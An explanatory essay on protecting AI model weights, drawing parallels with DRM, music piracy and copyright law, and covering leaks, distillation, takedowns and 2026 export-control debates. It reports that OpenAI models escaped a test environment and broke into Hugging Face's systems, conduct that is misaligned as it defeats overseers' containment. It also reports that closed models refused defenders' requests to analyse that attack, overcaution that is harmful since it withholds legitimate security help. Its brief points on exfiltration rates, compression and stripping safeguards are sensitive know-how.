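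Engineers developed earlier hardware of this kind partly for DRM, so that a seller could use a chip in a customer's PC to check remotely that nobody had tampered with the player. Anderson notes in *Copyright and DRM* that DRM is hard to combine with open-source software without trustworthy hardware, and that very similar techniques now protect users' data on cloud platforms.

The difference from DRM is who owns the machine. In DRM, the chip had to resist the PC's owner, who could open the case and work on it for months. On a developer's own servers, it has to resist an intruder or a rogue administrator, who must also get past other locks and guards. On rented servers, it also has to resist the cloud company, which has physical access to the machine but has signed a contract and would lose a lot of business if customers caught it stealing.

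The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing as the next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. It won't help if the approved software has a flaw that leaks the weights. The DRM problem returns if a developer lets customers run a closed model on their own premises, because the chip must then resist the machine's owner.

### Size as a form of protection

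The large size of digital music files once gave music companies unplanned protection against online copying. A CD held about 650 megabytes of uncompressed sound, too much to send over most connections in the 1990s. Then the MP3 format compressed a song to a few megabytes, and Anderson reports that by 1998 MP3 files made up about 40% of the network traffic at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

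The weights of the largest models are similarly protected by their size, which runs to terabytes. RAND considers this an advantage for the defender because a very large transfer is easier to notice and block. It recommends physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and a thief can send out 10 gigabytes a day without anyone noticing, the theft takes 200 days.

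Compression shortens the transfer time. Researchers reported in January 2026 that a thief could shrink a language model's weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss. Ordinary compression has to let a computer unpack the weights quickly whenever it needs them, but a thief can wait for a slower method to unpack them. At 16-fold compression, the 2 terabytes become 125 gigabytes, which take 12.5 days to send at the same rate. At 100-fold compression, they take two days.

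Unlike a record company in 1998, a developer can respond by tightening the limit on outgoing data. For stealing the weights to take 200 days again after 16-fold compression, the limit would have to be 0.625 gigabytes a day. At about four bytes of text per token, that is some 150 million tokens a day, and a busy service could easily need more for its legitimate answers. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

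The researchers also studied ways to make weights harder to compress or harder for an intruder to find. They preferred hidden marks that identify a stolen copy because these are cheap and work well, but they only help after the theft.

### Distillation

A viewer who can't copy a disc can record the screen instead. The nearest equivalent for a closed model is distillation, in which someone collects a large number of the model's answers and trains another model on them. Securing the weights doesn't prevent this, because distillation requires only the answers, which the developer sells.

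In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six AI companies based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). That month Anthropic (2026) published a report on misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, the report covers seven areas of harm, including distillation, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

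A model distilled from another model's answers is a much less complete copy than a recording of a film. The recording contains every scene, even if the picture is poor. The distilled model is a new one that its maker has to design and pay to train, and it resembles the original mainly in the areas the questions covered. For example, it learns little about chemistry from answers about programming. The maker also doesn't get the original weights, so can't remove their safeguards or study how they work.

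A closer copy takes many more answers, as the estimate by Cheng and colleagues implies. They all come from the developer's servers, so the developer can count them, cap the number per account and close suspicious accounts. RAND puts such caps in SL3. The caps can't be very tight, because honest business customers also send requests in bulk. A determined distiller can also get around the caps by opening more accounts.

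Distillation leaks a model's abilities, and a developer can slow this but probably not stop it. It is more like the trade in pirate satellite cards than the copying of DVDs, because the developer can change what it offers after discovering the problem. When the developer releases a better model, the distiller has to start collecting outputs again.

### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that several people had been using its models without permission. They were contractors at firms that label its data, and they had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The models they reached included Claude Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route stayed open for several weeks and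 gave access to Mythos for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, outsiders first reached the model on the day its limited release began.

This was a serious failure, and Anthropic didn't discover it by itself. But it contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody had taken the weights. The contractors could no longer query the model, but they could keep any answers they had already received, and those could still be dangerous.

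Closing the route would not have affected them if they had copied the weights. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards by fine-tuning, sell the model to another government or, if it was still unreleased, use it to speed up AI research. The thief would need suitable hardware, and Banerjee doubts that a country such as Russia has enough to compete with OpenAI on price. Private use needs much less hardware. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens.

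Banerjee also thinks a state would probably keep stolen weights to itself. Publishing them would damage its diplomatic relations, and the developer could recognise its own model, for instance by having trained it to respond to a secret phrase. A stolen model might therefore stay with a single thief for years, unlike a cracked film, which spreads widely. Activists who believed that all models should be open would not have these reasons to hold back, and once they had posted the weights, the developer could not take them back from anyone who had downloaded them.

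## After weights are public: takedowns, law and the policy argument

Once weights are on the internet, a developer can still ask websites to remove them, sue the people who share them, or hope a government will act. Meta was the first large company to try this with a language model.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta wanted outside researchers to study faults such as bias and invented facts, so it let approved applicants from universities, government bodies and other organisations download the weights under a non-commercial licence. The files contained no technical measure to stop recipients from sharing them.

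A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders also send each other pieces of the file, so there is no central server to shut down. On the same day a user proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Vice, as quoted in Fortune (2023), called it the first leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

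Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, complied with Meta's takedown requests. On 20 March Meta complained to GitHub about llama-dl, a small program that fetched the weights from elsewhere. In the notice, Meta (2023) claimed to own LLaMA and called the distribution copyright infringement. The next day GitHub disabled llama-dl and every copy that other users had made of it, 403 repositories (project folders) in all, but the weights were still available through the torrent.

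Users soon ran the models on ordinary equipment. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, one person ran the 13-billion-parameter model on a MacBook and another ran the largest on a single Nvidia A100 chip. At 16 bits per weight, the largest model takes up 130 gigabytes, more than an A100 can hold, but rounding each weight to 8 bits halves that. Stanford researchers who had fine-tuned LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca withheld its weights while they consulted Meta. The takedowns and the licence thus had the most effect on people who were already inclined to obey them, as copy protection did.

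In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak of LLaMA's weights. They argued that Meta should have expected the leak, and asked how many researchers it had approved, what it had done to stop the weights spreading, and whether it had considered letting researchers query the model on Meta's servers instead. The senators accepted that open models help research and competition, but complained that LLaMA would write a message from a fake son begging for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They added that nobody could now correct this in the leaked copies.

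Six weeks later Meta released the weights of Llama 2 to the public and allowed many commercial uses, so the leak had evidently not persuaded it to restrict access to its models. The worst uses the senators could name were fairly minor, such as automated conversations on Tinder. The episode is therefore good evidence of how weights spread, but not of the harm a more capable model would do.

### The Claude Code takedowns

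On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in a routine update. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, puts the code's length at 512,000 lines. It covered the software around the models and included no weights, so nobody could use it to run Claude without Anthropic's servers, but it showed competitors how Anthropic gets a model to work as an agent.

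After Anthropic's takedown request over the Claude Code leak, GitHub first disabled a network of about 8,100 repositories. According to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, Anthropic then narrowed the request to one repository and 96 copies. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes a developer who lost his copy of the public project although it contained none of the leaked code. By then another developer had used an AI tool to rewrite the leaked program in Python. His version stayed online and collected 100,000 "stars", GitHub's mark of approval, in a day.

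Anthropic's takedown was much broader than Meta's but didn't contain the leak any better. The leaked file was only 59.8 megabytes, though, and a 2-terabyte set of weights is more than 30,000 times as large. Fewer people would be able or willing to store and share a model that size, which would slow its spread but wouldn't stop a well-equipped group from keeping a copy.

### What the law can reach

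Meta's notice assumed that copyright covers weights. That is doubtful, because American copyright protects only works with a human author. Venable, a law firm, explains in *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026) that the rule excludes even program code if an AI system largely wrote it. An automatic procedure also produces a model's weights, adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts its training data well. A developer could answer that its staff chose the data and designed the procedure, but those choices concern how to produce the numbers, and it is hard to identify human expression in the result. GitHub's compliance doesn't settle the question, since a website can act on a takedown notice without a court deciding who owns the material.

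The DMCA's ban on circumvention faces the same difficulty, because it only covers locks on works that copyright protects. It also requires a lock to bypass, and people who downloaded LLaMA from the torrent didn't bypass one. Meta's notice didn't allege that anyone had. The ban would fit the encrypted models in phone apps better, at least where the encryption also guards ordinary copyrighted software. It fits refusal training badly, because a person who fine-tunes away a model's refusals already has full access to the weights and is changing what the model will write.

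Contracts and trade-secret law also offer limited protection. Meta could enforce its licence against the researchers it had approved, but not against strangers who downloaded the weights from the torrent, because they had never agreed to it. Trade-secret law protects only information that is still secret, which is why the Californian injunction against DeCSS, the DVD-unlocking program, failed.

A government could pass a law specifically against distributing certain weights. In the United States, such a law would raise the question of whether publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, and Mozilla warned officials in 2024 that courts might find export controls on published weights unconstitutional, citing rulings about source code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, sued for the right to publish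 an encryption program, and a federal appeals court agreed that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing. Other courts still followed the opinion's reasoning.

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2024) answers that those rulings covered code that people read. Weights are billions of numbers that even an expert can't read, and their main use is to make a computer do something. He borrows an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as a person who posts weights as a protest, or a ban that in effect stops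 people from using a model at all. Alec Muffett, a veteran security engineer, dismissed the article on his blog as "Poppycock" and predicted that people would print weights on T-shirts, as they had with DeCSS.

Rozenshtein has the better argument about how people use weights, but researchers do study them to learn how models work, and a court might give that more importance than he does. The dispute matters less than either side suggests. In the DeCSS case, the appeals court accepted that source code was speech but still upheld the ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did. A narrow law against publishing a dangerous model could survive similarly, though it would have no force over someone who posted the weights from another country.

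### From music files to model weights

Muffett (2025) makes the fullest comparison between copy control and weights in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, an essay dated 30 January. He was responding to RAND's advice on guarding weights, which he thought sensible for a company's personnel database but useless for frontier models. He says he had already watched three such efforts fail, over the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and copied music and films.

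Muffett spends most of the essay on Unix. The telephone company AT&T owned it and let universities see the source code under strict terms, which the universities largely ignored. Programmers copied the code privately and gained status from having it. This lasted from about 1975 to 1995, when Linux, a free system with open code, became a credible replacement. Most commercial versions of Unix then died out. He concludes that a developer should give its work away and try to innovate faster than everyone else, and that a company that relies on regulators to protect its lead will lose.

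The Unix example supports his commercial advice better than his claim about security. Leaked copies of AT&T's code had circulated for two decades without destroying its business, which was damaged instead by Linux, a system other people wrote independently. Today's equivalent is a rival that trains a good model and releases it, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did that same month, and guarding one's own weights does not prevent that. But RAND was also worried that a state or terrorist group could gain a dangerous ability by stealing weights. Unix's loss of market share to an open competitor is little evidence about whether delaying such a theft by a year would be worth the expense.

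Schneier reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in a Slate article he wrote with Jim Waldo, a computer scientist, three months after the LLaMA leak. Schneier and Waldo (2023), in *Big Tech Isn't Prepared for A.I.'s Next Chapter*, don't mention DRM. They argue that too many researchers in too many countries were by then modifying models for any government to control the research. In their view, governments could only regulate how law-abiding people use AI, or offer rewards for useful work. Their point about countries is close to Schneier's old law that the network has no political boundaries.

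Schneier and Waldo were right about modification, which anyone with a good laptop could soon do. Training a leading model from scratch still takes a lot of money and many advanced chips, so a government can still influence the few organisations able to do it. The blogger Scott Alexander made this distinction in August 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. In 2016 he feared that anyone who obtained an open model could become a leading laboratory. He now thinks they can use the model but not improve on it much.

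### The opposite conclusion

Others start from the same fact, that nobody can take weights back, and conclude that developers and governments should be more careful beforehand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass tests for cyber, biological and other dangers before release. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, applies similar reasoning to theft in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He grants that stopping skilled state hackers is extremely hard, but thinks weights are worth trying to protect.

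Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of harm each person has in mind. A film studio that removes nine pirated copies in ten might recover as much as nine-tenths of its lost sales. Suppose instead that 10,000 people hold a model, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing and able to cause a disaster with it. The chance that at least one will do so is above 99.9%. If takedowns remove nine copies in ten at random, the chance is still 63%. In practice takedowns would do worse, since the most determined people are the least likely to give up their copies.

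This calculation supports Amodei and Brundage on grave misuse, because preventing release keeps the number of holders near zero and no later measure comes close to that. For harms that grow with the number of users, such as spam or fake pornography, takedowns are more useful than the slogan about copying suggests. But prevention works only if nobody else releases a model with the same ability. If an equally capable model is already public, a developer who keeps weights secret protects a business and perhaps little else, and Muffett's advice looks much better.

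The cost of hardware might also hold back someone who has the weights. The Decoder's 2023 article *Meta's LLaMA leak* described the largest LLaMA models as too expensive for hobbyists to run, but affordable for organisations. The cost fell quickly, and in January 2025 Muffett linked to instructions for running a model ten times as large at home for $6,000. Cost still limits large-scale use, such as running thousands of agents at once.

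### What a delay is worth

A leaked or released model gradually falls behind the newest models, which are usually closed. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), cite an October 2025 estimate that open models trailed by about three months on average. Alexander puts the gap at about six months and expects it to last. He argues that the gap gives people time to learn what the best closed models can do and to prepare for open models that can do the same.

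The value of six months depends on the danger. Software companies can use a closed model to find flaws and repair many of them before criminals have an equally capable model. Biology is harder, as Amodei points out, because a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. A model that can help make a weapon in 2026 will still be dangerous in 2030 unless defences have improved by then.

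Alexander is neutral about a ban on open weights and would wait. He expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small disaster would come first and frighten governments into acting. He admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack in between. Even if a small attack did come first, a ban passed afterwards would stop only later releases. Everyone who had downloaded the model used in the attack would still have it, so waiting is safe only if that model can't do anything much worse.

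### Export controls and the 2026 dispute

American policy on these questions has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first export rule to cover the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The rule exempted all published weights, on the grounds that their benefits currently outweighed their risks. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to smuggle it. Each better open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule.

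A year later the same administration imposed a far stricter control on Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said the government was worried about ways of getting round the models' safeguards, which the company considered minor. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company switched both models off for everyone that night. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the order unprecedented. The department lifted the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

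Whatever its merits, the order could take effect within hours only because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled.

In July a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the performance of the leading American models, and officials discussed restricting such models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signers conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that outsiders can examine open models for faults. The letter had 25 signers at first and 235 by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

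Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei denied wanting a ban and said that forbidding American businesses to use open models would not stop criminals, but he disputed the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's business helps predict its position; Nvidia, for example, sells more chips if there are more models. That doesn't explain why Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, also signed.

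An incident that month gave the signers some evidence. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help because the material looked dangerous, so the company used open models on its own machines. The incident shows that filters on closed models can obstruct defenders. It doesn't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Giving trusted defenders access to less restricted closed models might also have solved the problem.

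By autumn Congress was trying to promote American open models and discourage Chinese ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill with both aims. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees' chairmen compared these models to the Huawei equipment that Congress later had to pay $5 billion to remove from telephone networks. They thought the models would be harder to remove, because a company can download one, alter it, rename it and build it into another product.

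The chairmen also wrote that Chinese models no longer stay safely six months behind in fields such as hacking. Their example was a new open-weight model from Zhipu, which in September matched Claude Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is close to the delay Alexander described, so the example casts less doubt on his estimate than on the idea that six months is a comfortable margin. The chairmen added that anyone could strip the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

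The joint report recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This would regulate how models are used, the only kind of regulation Schneier and Waldo thought would remain. It could help keep American firms from becoming dependent on Chinese suppliers, because those firms generally obey the law, but it does much less about attackers. No American rule about contractors would have stopped whoever broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

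Congress can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China, just as the DMCA couldn't close a foreign website that offered DeCSS. Amodei accepts that safety testing would have to include China to be effective. He thinks the Chinese government might agree to some of it because a biological attack would threaten China too. According to the chairmen, the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.
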